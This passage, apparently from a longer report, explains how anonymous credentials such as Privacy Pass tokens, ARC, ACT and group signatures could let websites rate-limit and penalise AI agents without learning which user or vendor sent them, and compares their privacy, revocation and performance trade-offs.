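How much collusion reveals about a user depends on what the attester already knows. In the first deployment of Privacy Pass, Cloudflare played all three roles. It gave tokens to people who had solved a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from bots), so that users of the anonymity network Tor would see fewer of them. Solving a puzzle doesn't reveal who solved it, so Cloudflare had little identifying information to connect to a later visit. But AI has made these puzzles a poor test. According to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, bots now solve them faster and more reliably than people do. The alternatives, such as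 checking an account or a device, usually identify the user to the attester, so it matters more that the attester doesn't share its records.

In *Secdir last call review of draft-ietf-privacypass-architecture-13*, Smith (2023) thought the design relied too heavily on the attester, which both the client and the issuer have to trust even though the client treats the issuer as an adversary. He also warned that colluding parties could each obtain everything the client had disclosed. The final architecture assumes that separate organisations don't collude and leaves open how to enforce this.

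### Apple's Private Access Tokens

Apple brought Privacy Pass to its own devices in 2022 under the name Private Access Tokens. Users rely on device attestation instead of solving a puzzle. In attestation, the manufacturer's built-in hardware and software prove what is running on the device. Each user gets a limited batch of single-use tokens, which Apple's system renews. A token shows a website that the visitor has an approved device, but the website can't use the tokens to link that visit to others.

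The design splits the work between an attester, which vouches for the device, and an independent issuer, which signs the tokens. The attester can recognise the device, so it shouldn't know which sites the device visits, while the issuer may be closer to the sites, so it shouldn't be able to identify the device. Mozilla notes in a footnote that users have to trust the two not to collude, because together they could track people's use of the system.

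Mozilla doesn't explain how the tracking would work, given that the mathematics of blind signatures holds even if everyone shares records. Davidson and colleagues describe two ways it could happen in a Privacy Pass system. Some proposed token types reveal to the issuer which site a token is for, so that it can enforce limits. An issuer of that kind and an attester that knows the device could together list the sites each device had visited. Even with ordinary blind signatures, a company that both issued tokens and handled traffic for the sites could compare when it signed a token with when a site received one. The attester's records would then connect the visit to a device.

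The split is workable for Apple because it can choose its partners. Mozilla objects that the web is open to everyone, so in a larger system anyone could play either role, and users would have no good reason to assume that two given companies were independent. It also objects to tying access to a small number of hardware makers.

Mozilla lists several other deployments of Privacy Pass. Apple uses it to admit users to Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI models on its servers, and to Private Relay, which hides their network addresses. Chrome uses it for a similar feature, and the search engine Kagi uses it so that subscribers can search without linking their queries to their accounts. In all these cases, a few parties agreed in advance on who would issue tokens and who would accept them. These deployments show that the cryptography works at scale, but they provide little evidence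 about whether thousands of unrelated sites would accept tokens from agents.

### The AI platform as attester

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (October 2025) applies the scheme to agents to keep one abusive customer from getting a whole AI platform blocked. The platform's agents share network addresses, software and hardware, so a site under attack often can't tell the attacker from someone ordering a pizza. Web Bot Auth identifies the platform, but Cloudflare rejects extending it to individual users because it would risk their privacy.

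In Cloudflare's example, the AI platform is the attester. After a user logs in, the platform lets them obtain up to 100 tokens an hour from an issuer, and the agent spends one on each request. The platform has a reason to enforce the limit because the issuer can stop trusting it if it allows too many tokens.

This hides the user from the shop, which learns only that some customer within a quota is behind the request.

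The user has much less protection from the agent's vendor. Privacy Pass assumes that the client is separate from the attester, which may be true of an agent that runs in the user's own browser. But many agents run on the vendor's servers, where the vendor's software generates the nonce, blinds it and reads the pages. The vendor can therefore record which customer spent which token and where. If a shop sent it a nonce, the vendor could look up the customer, however good the blinding was. For these agents, blind signatures protect the user from the shop and the issuer only as long as the vendor doesn't help them identify the user.

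People can also get around the quota by pooling tokens. Tokens aren't tied to whoever obtained them, so a thousand accounts could each collect 100 tokens an hour and pass all 100,000 to one scraper. Davidson and colleagues call this a hoarding attack. A hostile site can also use up an agent's quota by sending it repeated challenges, unless the agent limits how many tokens it will redeem there.

### When the issuer's key reveals the platform

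If OpenAI issued the tokens itself, the key that verifies them would reveal OpenAI as the vendor. The same is true of any credential that a vendor signs for its own agents.

The vendor can stay hidden if an independent issuer signs tokens for several platforms with the same key. Davidson and colleagues specify that the site learns the issuer but not which attester approved the client. A shop would then know only that the visitor came from one of, say, eight AI platforms.

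The issuer could undo this protection without changing the protocol. If it used a separate key for each of the eight platforms, every token would carry three extra bits, enough to identify the platform. Basic tokens can't carry such information any other way, since a site learns only whether they are valid. But the IETF draft *Issuance Protocols Public Metadata* (May 2026) would let issuers add data that the site can read. This has legitimate uses, but a field for the platform's name would defeat the purpose of sharing an issuer.

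Tokens can also reveal the vendor by accident. When an issuer replaces its key, agents with tokens from before the change can be told apart from agents with newer ones. If one vendor stocks up on tokens and the others fetch theirs as needed, the old key may identify that vendor for a while. Using many issuers can also expose the vendor. A shop that asks for tokens from ten issuers in turn could see up to 1,024 patterns of which ones an agent can supply, and each vendor's agents might have their own pattern. Davidson and colleagues recommend that clients limit the number of issuers they use, and Pauly and colleagues say a client should answer only one of the challenges it receives and choose it consistently.

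Sites have a reason to prefer separate keys. If the eight platforms share a key and one fails to control its users, a shop can't tell that platform's tokens from the others'. Davidson and colleagues conclude that sites can't trust any of the issuer's tokens until the faulty attester is fixed or removed. A careful vendor that shares an issuer with a careless one may therefore lose access. It could avoid this by using its own key, but sites could then identify the vendor from its agents' tokens.

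### Three limits for agents

Cloudflare finds single-use tokens a poor fit for agents for three reasons, even apart from the question of the vendor.

The computation and traffic needed to issue tokens grow in proportion to their number. With 2,048-bit RSA, the agent sends 256 bytes and receives 256 bytes for every token, or about half a megabyte for a thousand tokens. An agent comparing washing machines would need that thousand if it opened 50 pages at each of 20 shops. The IETF's *Batched Tokens* (2024), a draft, would reduce the work for the oblivious-function version by covering many tokens with one proof, but each token would still need its own blinded value. This is the least serious of the three problems. The BBC serves 100 million pages to bots on its busiest days. If each page required an RSA token, issuing the tokens would take about 50 gigabytes of traffic, spread across all the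 agents and issuers. Cloudflare calls the overhead manageable, though not ideal.

An agent also can't safely show the same token to more than one site, because the sites could compare nonces and see that the same agent had visited them. It therefore needs a fresh token for each request. This means the quota limits a user's total requests across the web, while a shop usually cares about requests to its own servers. A user with 100 tokens can use them all at one small shop, and 10,000 users of the same platform could send it a million requests in an hour without anyone exceeding the quota. The platform can't use the tokens to set a separate limit for each shop, because the blinding hides the shop's name from it. Sites need a credential that allows a certain number of visits to each of them without letting them link those visits.

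The third problem, and the most important for accountability, is that nobody can cancel one user's tokens after the issuer has signed them. If an agent begins attacking the shop with its first token, the shop can refuse that request, but the user still has 99 tokens and the shop can't recognise them. The issuer could withdraw its key, but that would also cancel every honest user's tokens. Smaller batches and keys that expire sooner would limit the damage, but agents would have to return to the issuer more often, and each change of key would divide the crowd again.

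## Credentials that carry a request limit or a balance

Two later designs replace an agent's batch of single-use tokens with one reusable credential. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) let an agent make a fixed number of requests to each site, and no site can link those requests to one another. Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) give an agent a balance that a site can reduce or refuse to renew without seeing the amount. Engineers at Apple, Google and Cloudflare proposed the two designs as extensions of Privacy Pass. The IETF's Privacy Pass group dropped ARC in July 2026 because a future quantum computer could undo its anonymity. ACT is not yet a standard.

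### An allowance at every site

*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies ARC. The agent gets its credential in a single exchange with the issuer. For each request, it then computes a "presentation", made up of a one-time tag that acts as the nullifier and a proof that the agent holds a valid credential. The tag depends on a context, a public string such as the shop's domain name and the date. If the washing-machine shop allows 100 requests a day, one credential lets the agent make 100 different tags for that shop today, another 100 for a competing shop, and 100 more for each of them tomorrow.

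The agent doesn't have to decide in advance which shops it will visit, and the issuer never learns which ones it visits. Cloudflare calls this late origin-binding. The agent can also send all 100 requests at once, because no presentation depends on the reply to an earlier one.

The limit applies to each credential separately, so a large group of users can still overwhelm one shop, as they can with tokens. The shop therefore also needs the issuer to make credentials hard to collect.

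### Computing a code on a hidden number

ARC relies on an algebraic message authentication code. A message authentication code is a short value computed from a message and a secret key, and checking it requires the same key. The issuer has to see the message to compute an ordinary code. An algebraic code uses the same kind of group arithmetic as the oblivious function behind Privacy Pass's second type of token, which lets the issuer compute the code on a number it can't see.

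Let the issuer's private key be two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, and let *k* be a random secret that the agent chooses. The code for *k* is a pair of group elements, U and V, where

V = U^(*x*₀ + *x*₁*k*)

The agent gets the pair without revealing *k*:

1. The agent picks a random blinding factor *r* and sends the issuer C = G^*k* · H^*r*, where G and H are fixed public elements. C is a *commitment* to *k*. It hides *k* completely, since every other value of *k* would give the same C with some other *r*. But the agent can't later pretend that C contains a different number.
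2. The issuer picks a random number *b* and returns U = G^*b*, together with (G^*x*₀ · C^*x*₁)^*b* and H^(*bx*₁).
3. The second of these values equals V multiplied by H^(*bx*₁*r*). The agent knows *r*, so it can compute the extra factor from the third value and divide it out, which leaves V.

The full protocol adds a third private number, which ties the credential to a public label called the request context. It also adds zero-knowledge proofs that each side followed the steps, so the issuer can't secretly use a special key for one agent.

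The algebra also makes the credential reusable. If the agent raises U and V to the same random power, it gets a new pair that is still valid for the same *k*. For example, take *x*₀ = 3, *x*₁ = 5 and *k* = 7, so the exponent *x*₀ + *x*₁*k* is 38. Keep only remainders after division by 23. If U is 2, then V is 2³⁸ mod 23 = 9. Cubing both gives 8 and 16, and the new pair is valid because 8³⁸ mod 23 is also 16. In a group of realistic size, nobody can tell that the new pair came from the old one.

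The shop needs *k* to check a pair directly, but seeing *k* would let it recognise the agent. So the agent sends the new U with commitments to *k* and the new V. The shop applies *x*₀ and *x*₁ to these hidden values. If the code is valid, everything cancels except the random factors the agent added. The agent then proves in zero knowledge that it knows those factors.

The tag comes from the same secret:

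tag = T^(1/(*k* + *i*))

Here T is the context hashed to a group element, and *i* is a counter that runs from 0 to N − 1, where N is the shop's limit. (Dividing by *k* + *i* means multiplying by its inverse, as with the blinding factor in RSA.) An agent that tries to make more than N requests has to reuse a value of *i*, which produces a tag the shop has already recorded. T is different at another shop, so all the tags are different too.

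ARC can hide the agent's vendor as well as its user if several vendors' agents get credentials under the same issuer key and request context. The shop needs to know the request context to check a presentation, so an issuer that used a different context for each vendor would reveal the vendor at every visit.

### Proving that a number is in range

The agent still has to show that its counter is below N. It can do this with a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies between two limits without revealing the number. In ARC's 2025 version, the agent revealed its counter instead, which made heavy users easier to follow from visit to visit because few visitors have a counter as high as 900. ACT also needs a range proof, to show that an agent's balance covers a request.

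Cloudflare explains the method with an account that can hold about a thousand credits and has a balance of 12. In binary, 12 is 1100:

12 = 8 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0

The agent makes a commitment to the balance and a separate commitment to each binary digit. For each digit *d* it proves that *d* is 0 or 1, which is the same as proving that *d*(*d* − 1) = 0. The site then checks that the digits add up to the balance. It can do this without opening the commitments, because multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them. If D₀ is the commitment to the last digit, D₁ to the one before it and so on, the site checks that

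D₀ · D₁² · D₂⁴ · D₃⁸ = C

with further terms up to the tenth digit, where C is now the commitment to the balance.

Requiring the balance to fit in ten binary digits rules out an overdrawn account, because the numbers in these commitments wrap around, like hours on a clock, after roughly 2²⁵². A balance of −1 therefore becomes a number with 253 binary digits, which is too large to write with ten.

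Writing 12 in binary proves only that the balance isn't negative, so a balance of zero would also pass. To prove that the balance is positive, the agent first subtracts one credit and gives the proof for 11, or 1011 in binary. A balance of zero would become −1 and fail. ACT works this way, but subtracts the price of the request instead of one credit.

The proof gets longer with every digit. A limit of about a thousand takes ten digits, and a limit of a million takes twenty.

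### A balance the site can change but not read

ACT hides an agent's balance from the site. With ordinary blind signatures, the agent could show a counter that the site lowers at each visit, but the site could then give one agent an unusual number and recognise that agent next time. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) gives the example of a customer who buys 1,000 credits and spends 50 on a request.

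1. The customer's software chooses a random nullifier and sends a commitment to it. The issuer adds 1,000 credits to the commitment and signs the result without seeing the nullifier.
2. To spend 50 credits, the software reveals the nullifier and the price. It proves that it holds a valid signature on that nullifier and on some balance, and that the balance minus 50 isn't negative.
3. The issuer checks that nobody has used the nullifier before and records it. It then multiplies the digit commitments from the range proof together. The product is a commitment to the remaining 950 credits, to which the software has also added a new nullifier.
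4. The issuer signs this product and sends back the signature, called the refund. The software now has a new token worth 950 credits, and the issuer has seen neither the balance nor the new nullifier.

The issuer can also refund some of the credits it charges. It might charge 50 credits in advance and return 40 if the request takes little work.

Spending a token invalidates it, so the agent has to wait for the refund before making its next request. Schlesinger and Meunier (2026), in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, treat this as an advantage. If someone copies a credential to a hundred machines, only the first to spend it succeeds. The wait also slows down an honest agent that wants to open 50 product pages at once, although it could spend the credits for several pages together if the shop allowed it.

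A lost reply causes more trouble in ACT than in ARC. If the connection drops after the agent has spent its token, the agent has neither the old token nor the new one. Schlesinger and Katz therefore require issuers to keep each refund available for a while, so the agent can ask for it again.

The site still sees the number of credits charged, the time, the network address and a context value, which would identify the agent if the issuer gave each agent a different one. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* lists as an advantage over the other schemes that an issuer can give different limits to different users or bots "without impacting privacy". But different limits can reveal the vendor. Suppose OpenAI's agents start with 1,000 credits and all others with 100. A shop could ask each visitor for 500 credits and return 499 of them. Only OpenAI's agents would have enough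 credits, so the shop would learn the vendor and the agent would lose one credit.

An agent could protect itself by refusing unusual prices, or the rules could forbid them. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *MoLE Protocols*, impose such a rule on a related scheme, which builds a balance from ordinary Privacy Pass tokens worth 1, 2, 4, 8 units and so on. A site must ask every client under the same policy for the same amount. (The MoLE design can also use ACT itself.)

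### What the schemes cost

Cloudflare measured all four kinds of credential in October 2025, using its own Go code and its cryptographic library, CIRCL. It used a 2,048-bit key for blind RSA and the elliptic-curve group ristretto255 for the others, and it set the limit for ARC and ACT at 1,000 requests. It reported the time for each step separately. The totals below are the sums of those times for 1,000 requests, including issuance. "Server" covers both the issuer and the site.

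| Scheme | Server time | Agent's time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious-function tokens, issued in bulk | 0.16 s | 0.23 s | 160 kB |
| ARC, without a range proof | 0.74 s | 0.74 s | 289 kB |
| ACT | 1.79 s | 2.25 s | 2,008 kB |
| Blind RSA tokens | 2.73 s | 0.10 s | 812 kB |

Reusable credentials save the most computation and bandwidth during issuance. Issuing an ARC credential good for 1,000 requests takes the issuer 1.35 milliseconds, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 oblivious-function tokens and 2.7 seconds for 1,000 RSA tokens. The issuance messages total 672 bytes for ARC and 317 bytes for ACT, compared with half a megabyte for the RSA tokens.

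The reusable credentials lose that advantage when agents use them. A server takes 740 microseconds to check an ARC presentation and 1,785 to check an ACT payment and sign the refund, but only 57 to check an oblivious-function token and 37 to check an RSA one. Cloudflare concludes that single-use tokens currently take less server time overall. Its figures support this for oblivious-function tokens but not for blind RSA, which takes more time than either reusable credential because each signature takes 2,690 microseconds. RSA still takes the least time for a shop that only checks tokens and leaves the signing to someone else.

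The ARC figures are also out of date. Cloudflare tested a version that revealed the counter and had 288-byte presentations. The February 2026 version from Yun and colleagues adds a range proof, and by their formula a presentation with a limit of 1,000 takes 1,647 bytes, close to ACT's 1,867 bytes for a payment. It must also take longer to check, as a message in the IETF's *Call for adoption* (2025) had warned, and ACT's checking time is probably a better guide to the new version's than Cloudflare's ARC figure.

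The computing, traffic and storage requirements don't look prohibitive. On its busiest days, the BBC serves 100 million pages to bots. If each page required an ACT payment, checking the payments would keep about two processor cores busy all day at Cloudflare's speeds. The messages would add about 200 gigabytes of traffic, and the list of used nullifiers would grow by 3.2 gigabytes. The BBC could delete old entries once the credentials behind them had expired.

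### Penalising an agent the site can't identify

ARC on its own has the same weakness as single-use tokens: a site can't cut off an agent that misbehaves.

Cloudflare first considers adding a Privacy Pass token to ARC. The agent shows a token with each presentation, and the site replaces it if the request is acceptable or keeps it to cut the agent off. The agent can visit only one site at a time, since it has to wait for a new token. If one site doesn't replace the token, the agent loses access everywhere, even if its offence was ignoring a robots.txt rule that other sites don't have. The site also has to judge the agent on a single request, although many attacks are visible only across multiple requests.

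Cloudflare's preferred design combines ARC with ACT. The ARC credential has a limit of one, so the agent can use it once at each site, in exchange for an ACT balance for that site. The following example uses invented numbers.

1. The agent shows the shop its ARC credential. The shop records the tag and gives the agent an ACT token worth 100 credits.
2. The agent puts up 30 credits with each request. If the request looks ordinary, the shop returns 29 of them.
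3. If the request looks suspicious, such as a failed attempt to log in to someone's account, the shop returns none.
4. If the shop is confident that it is under attack, it doesn't sign a refund at all, and the agent's remaining balance is gone.

Three suspicious requests leave the agent with at most 10 credits, which isn't enough for a fourth. The shop judges each request separately and never learns that all three came from the same agent, but the penalties add up in a balance that the agent carries and can't alter. If the agent goes back to the entrance with the same ARC credential, it produces the same tag, and the shop turns it away until the context changes, perhaps the next day. Each shop gives the agent a separate balance, so the agent can visit several shops at once, and penalties at one don't reduce its balance at another.

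This nearly gives the shop what it wants from a name, which is a way to penalise whoever is responsible for bad behaviour, without revealing whose agent to target. But the penalty lasts only until the agent gets another ARC credential, so its effectiveness depends on how strictly the issuer hands them out.

The agent has much less protection against the shop. Schlesinger and Meunier acknowledge that clients have "no cryptographic recourse" if a site accepts a valid payment and then withholds the refund. They suggest that clients could track which sites do this and avoid them. A dishonest shop can't single out one vendor's agents if it can't recognise them, but it can still withhold refunds from agents that do things it dislikes, such as comparing prices.

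Cloudflare also built a small demonstration using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI agents to call outside tools. A pizzeria's server offers one tool that issues an ACT credential worth three requests and another that spends a credit to fetch the menu. The server could require the agent to log in or do some computation before issuing the credential. Cloudflare called the tools by hand through a testing program, and the balance fell by one with each menu request. This shows that ACT fits into the way agents already use tools. The demonstration had only one client and no attacker, so it did not test how many other clients each one would be hidden among or whether the penalties would deter abuse.

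### Why the site needs the issuer's key

To check an ARC presentation, a shop has to apply *x*₀ and *x*₁, the issuer's private key, to the hidden values. Checking an ACT payment also requires the issuer's private key. As with oblivious-function tokens, a site that held the key could also create credentials, so an issuer can share it only with sites it trusts completely. Schlesinger and Meunier say ACT works only if the same organisation runs the issuer and the site. Cloudflare says a credential it issued would work only at sites behind Cloudflare.

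A shop outside that network could issue its own credentials, but it would then have to vet each agent itself or rely on someone else's word, and that first contact could reveal the vendor. Each agent would also be hidden only among the agents that visit that shop. Alternatively, the shop could send every presentation to the network to check, which would add a delay and reveal to the network when agents visit the shop. A large network hides each agent among more agents, so privacy as well as convenience would favour the few companies that already handle traffic for many sites.

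Cloudflare's suggested way out is BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham. ACT already uses a form of them that only the issuer can check. The issuer's private key is a number *x*, and its signature on a commitment B is a random number *w* together with

A = B^(1/(*x* + *w*))

To check it, someone has to confirm that A^(*x* + *w*) = B, which seems to require *x*. The public form of BBS avoids this with a pairing, an operation *e* that combines elements of two groups so that powers can move from one to the other: *e*(P^*a*, Q) = *e*(P, Q^*a*). If the issuer publishes Q^*x*, anyone can check that

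*e*(A, Q^*x* · Q^*w*) = *e*(B, Q)

without learning *x*. An agent would give a zero-knowledge proof of this equation instead of showing A, because a shop that saw A twice would recognise it.

Yun and colleagues decided against BBS for ARC because less software and hardware supports pairings than ordinary elliptic curves. They also considered the versions of BBS without pairings, but judged that these needed more analysis before anyone could deploy them safely. ACT uses one of these versions, so its designers evidently have fewer doubts about its safety, which independent cryptographers have not yet settled.

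On 16 February 2026, Schlesinger and Katz published an experimental version of ACT that uses pairings and lets anyone with the public key check a payment. They suggest it for outside auditors and for services that relay traffic. An independent shop could use it to confirm that an agent had paid, but only the issuer could sign the refund, so the issuer would have to take part in every visit. Shops that accepted the same credentials would also need to share a list of used nullifiers, or an agent could spend the same token at each of them.

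### Quantum computers and the end of ARC

According to the IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2025), the Privacy Pass group adopted ARC on 22 October 2025, on condition that a panel of cryptographers approve it before the group finished its work. The group stopped work on it on 22 July 2026. According to the document history of the companion draft by Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood (2026), *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, it stopped because nobody had found an attractive version whose presentations would stay unlinkable against a quantum computer. Both ARC drafts expired in September.

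Patton (2026) had explained the weakness to the group that May in *Late binding with PQ privacy*. A quantum computer could work out *k* + *i* from a tag, T^(1/(*k* + *i*)). The secret *k* is a random number of about 76 decimal digits, while *i* is at most N − 1. If two tags give numbers that differ by less than 1,000, they almost certainly come from the same credential. Someone could record tags today, wait for a quantum computer and then link an agent's visits, even to different shops.

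ACT doesn't have this problem because its nullifiers are unrelated random numbers, and the issuer sees each one beforehand only inside a commitment that hides it completely. A quantum computer could forge ACT credentials, as it could forge today's Privacy Pass tokens, but it couldn't link old ones. Patton thinks quantum computers could arrive as early as 2029 but considers forgery the less urgent danger, since the first attackers would have more valuable things to forge than tokens. An issuer can also replace its keys once quantum computers arrive, but it can't take back tags that someone has already recorded.

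Linking visits years later can't change the pages an agent saw at the time. Sites could use the weakness to target content only if they had access to quantum computers while agents were still presenting ARC credentials. The greater risk is to the user, whose history of searches and purchases might still be sensitive.

No complete replacement exists yet. Patton describes a repair by Michael Rosenberg and Michele Orrù that computes the tags from a random polynomial of degree N, which the agent commits to when it gets the credential. It takes N + 1 points to determine such a polynomial, so N tags reveal nothing that would link them, however powerful the attacker's computer. But N limits the agent's total tags across all sites, and the computation grows in proportion to N, which rules out high limits. Patton suggests using the polynomial only for the entry ticket at each site and ACT for everything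 after it, so the agent would need one tag per site instead of one per request. Nobody has yet analysed the security of the whole design.

As of August 2026, the ACT drafts by Schlesinger and Katz and by Schlesinger and Meunier were still individual proposals that no IETF group had adopted. Schlesinger told the IETF in November 2025 that Cloudflare and Google were exploring ACT to limit requests from AI agents, and that the Chrome and Firefox teams were looking at similar technology for the web. Patton describes ACT-style credentials that a quantum computer couldn't forge as "on the horizon".

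## Group signatures, where an authority can lift the anonymity

A shop can punish an agent by withholding its credits without knowing whose agent it is, but it can't claim damages or get the vendor to fix a fault. For that, someone must be able to identify the sender of a request. A group signature lets any member of a group sign a message on the group's behalf, and anyone can check that some member signed it. Each signature also contains the signer's encrypted identity, which an authority called the opener has the key to decrypt.

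### What a group signature guarantees

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) gives a modern definition, in which the opener is separate from the issuer, who admits members. The main operations are:

- Join: a new member and the issuer run a short protocol. The member gets a signing key, and the issuer adds the member to a register.
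- Sign: the member signs a message with that key.
- Verify: anyone can check the signature with the group's public key.
- Open: the opener works out which member signed, and produces a proof that others can check.

Anonymity means that nobody except the opener can tell which member signed a message, or whether the same member signed two messages. Traceability means that members can't make a valid signature that the opener can't trace, even if they pool their keys. The scheme must also prevent framing, so not even the opener can produce a signature that traces to a member who didn't make it.

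*Short Group Signatures* (Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, 2004) presents the best-known construction. It was motivated by a US government project in which cars would broadcast their speed and location to one another, and drivers needed protection from being followed. If all cars formed one group, a receiver could confirm that a message came from a real car without learning which one. Earlier group signatures exceeded the project's limit of 250 bytes per signature.

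### How one signature works

The scheme uses the same algebra as the BBS signatures described above. The issuer's private key is again *x*, and Q^*x* is public. B is now a public element that is the same for every member.

A member's certificate is a random number *w* together with

A = B^(1/(*x* + *w*))

Only someone who knows *x* can create such a pair. *A* also identifies the member in the register. The opener has a separate private key, made up of the numbers *s* and *t*. The opener also publishes three elements *u*, *v* and *h* for which *u*^*s* = *v*^*t* = *h*.

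To sign a message, the agent does the following:

1. It picks random numbers *a* and *b* and encrypts A as three values: T₁ = *u*^*a*, T₂ = *v*^*b* and T₃ = A · *h*^(*a* + *b*).
2. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows *a*, *b* and *w*, and that the A inside the encryption satisfies the pairing equation *e*(A, Q^*x* · Q^*w*) = *e*(B, Q). In other words, the encrypted identity belongs to a genuine certificate that the agent holds.
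3. It ties the proof to the message. In an interactive proof, the verifier sends a random challenge that the prover has to answer. Here the agent computes the challenge itself, by hashing the message with the values it has already committed to. If anyone changes the message, the challenge changes and the proof fails.

To open the signature, the opener computes T₁^*s* · T₂^*t*, which equals *h*^(*a* + *b*). The opener then divides T₃ by this value to get A, and looks up in the register whose it is.

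This example uses only remainders after division by 23, with *s* = 3, *t* = 5, *u* = 9, *v* = 8 and *h* = 16. A member whose A is 13 picks *a* = 2 and *b* = 4 and sends 12, 2 and 6. The opener computes 12³ × 2⁵ mod 23 = 4, then divides 6 by 4 to get 13, because 13 × 4 leaves a remainder of 6. Next time the member picks *a* = 1 and *b* = 3 and sends 9, 6 and 2, from which the opener again recovers 13. In a group of realistic size, nobody without the opener's key could tell that the same member had sent both.

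Without the proof in step 2, a member could encrypt a meaningless number, so the opener would identify nobody. It could also encrypt another member's A, so the opener would accuse the wrong member.

The signature takes 192 bytes, at a level of security that is now too low. On BLS12-381, a commonly used curve, the same nine values would take 336 bytes, less than a fifth the size of an ACT payment. However, an ACT payment also enforces a balance, while a group signature doesn't limit how often a member signs.

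In the 2004 scheme, the issuer creates each member's full key, so a dishonest issuer could frame a member. Boneh and colleagues describe a fix in which the member adds a secret number that the issuer never sees. Their proof of anonymity assumes that an attacker can't get signatures opened. They consider this reasonable because access to opening will probably be tightly controlled. But a site that could report signatures and learn the results would have some of that access.

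Expelling a member takes an elegant piece of algebra. A revocation authority publishes the expelled member's certificate, A₁ and *w*₁. Everyone then updates the public key, with A₁ taking the place of B, and each remaining member computes a new certificate from its old one:

A′ = (A₁ / A)^(1/(*w* − *w*₁))

The expelled member can't do this because its *w* is *w*₁, so it would have to divide by zero. The drawback is that every other member has to update its key after each expulsion.

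### Ring signatures and tokens

A ring signature has no issuer and no opener. The signer combines their own public key with other people's, without asking them, and signs as an unnamed member of that set. *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) describes this anonymity as essential for whistleblowers but limiting where people also want accountability. Some versions let anyone see that two signatures came from the same signer without revealing who the signer is.

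In principle, vendors could use ring signatures without setting up an organisation. Web Bot Auth already requires them to publish their keys, so OpenAI's agent could sign as "OpenAI, Google or Amazon" if sites agreed to accept such signatures. Google and Amazon would then also be under suspicion for whatever the agent did, and there would be no opener to identify the signer and clear them.

| | Who decides the group | Who can identify the signer | Can a site link two uses? |
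|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use token | Issuer | Nobody, from the token alone | No |
| Ring signature | Signer | Nobody | Only in linkable versions |
| Group signature | Issuer | Opener | No |
| Hardware attestation (DAA, EPID) | Issuer | Nobody | Only if the signer uses a fixed name for the site |

### Group signatures without an opener, in hardware

Chip makers adopted a relative of group signatures for attestation, the kind of device check behind Apple's Private Access Tokens. Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published direct anonymous attestation (DAA) in 2004, and the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, included it in its specification for the TPM, a security chip found in many PCs. Each chip holds a secret number *f* and a signature on it, which the issuer made without seeing *f*. The chip proves in zero knowledge that it holds both. The proof shows a site that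 a genuine chip is present but not which one. DAA leaves out the encrypted identity, so nobody can open the signature later to identify the chip.

DAA offers optional linking instead. With each signature the chip sends

K = J^*f*

where J is a group element. If J is a hash of the site's name, the chip sends that site the same K every time, so the site can recognise it. Another site gets a K that nobody can match to the first. If the chip picks J at random, no site can link its visits.

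The same value makes revocation possible. If someone extracts *f* from a broken chip and publishes it, sites can put it on a revocation list, compute J^*f* for each visitor's J and refuse any visitor whose K matches. This works only for leaked secrets. Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which Brickell and Jiangtao Li designed a few years later, adds a list for signers whose secret nobody knows. This list contains the J and K from each offending signature, and every signer has to prove in zero knowledge that its own *f* doesn't turn any listed J into the K paired with it. The offender can't prove this and loses access, without anyone learning which chip it is. Every honest signer has to produce one more proof for each entry on the list. Intel used EPID to attest SGX, the protected areas of its processors, but closed that service in 2025 in favour of ordinary signatures.

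EPID's second list would suit agents because it can cut off a misbehaving agent without an opener. Linking is riskier, because if OpenAI used one secret for all its agents, they would all send a shop the same K. A shop employee could send ChatGPT's agent to the shop's site, note the K and recognise every OpenAI agent from then on. With linking, the vendor can stay hidden only if each customer has a separate secret.

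### Vendors as the group

No published scheme seems to use group signatures for agents that visit websites. Standards work has mostly taken a different approach, and *AI Identity* (2026) finds that the dominant one is to treat agents as workloads, pieces of running software that each receive a named identity. The closest proposal may be ACTA, a research draft on agent credentials, but according to the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, it leaves open how several parties could jointly unmask a malicious agent. There is still demand for some kind of tracing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "traceable identity" among its principles, so that people can establish after the fact which agent did what, and on whose behalf.

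Applied to the washing-machine shop, the scheme might run as follows.

1. Eight vendors join a group run by an industry body. Each gets a signing key.
2. The agent signs its request, including the shop's domain, the page and the time. The shop learns that one of the eight vendors sent it.
3. Later, someone uses an agent to try stolen passwords on the shop's login page. The shop sends those signed requests to the opener.
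4. The opener identifies the vendor and asks it to stop the customer, whom the vendor can find in its own logs.

The opener identifies the vendor only after the shop has served the page, so the shop can't use the name to alter that page. The opener still shouldn't give the shop the name, because a shop could report a few hundred ordinary visits as abuse and use the answers to learn how each vendor's agents behave, which would help it recognise them next time. If the opener deals with the vendor directly, the abuse can stop without the shop learning the vendor's name. A shop that wants damages would need the name, and a court could decide whether to release it.

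A court could also try to trace a spent token by ordering all eight vendors to search their logs for it. But a group signature identifies the vendor even if the vendor has deleted its logs or lies.

The opener has more trouble with a flood of requests. If 10,000 suspicious requests arrive mixed with honest ones, the shop can't tell which belong together, and opening all of them would unmask the honest senders too. *Lacan* (Takada, Yoshinaka and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for anonymous networks, uses a variant called traceable signatures that helps with this. After opening one signature, the group's manager can release a trapdoor, a value for finding every other signature by the same member. This would work well if each customer were a member. If the members were vendors, a trapdoor released because of one bad OpenAI customer would expose every visit by every OpenAI agent, including past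 visits that a site had recorded.

Making customers the members avoids this, but then the opener can unmask individual people.

### Who may open, and on what evidence

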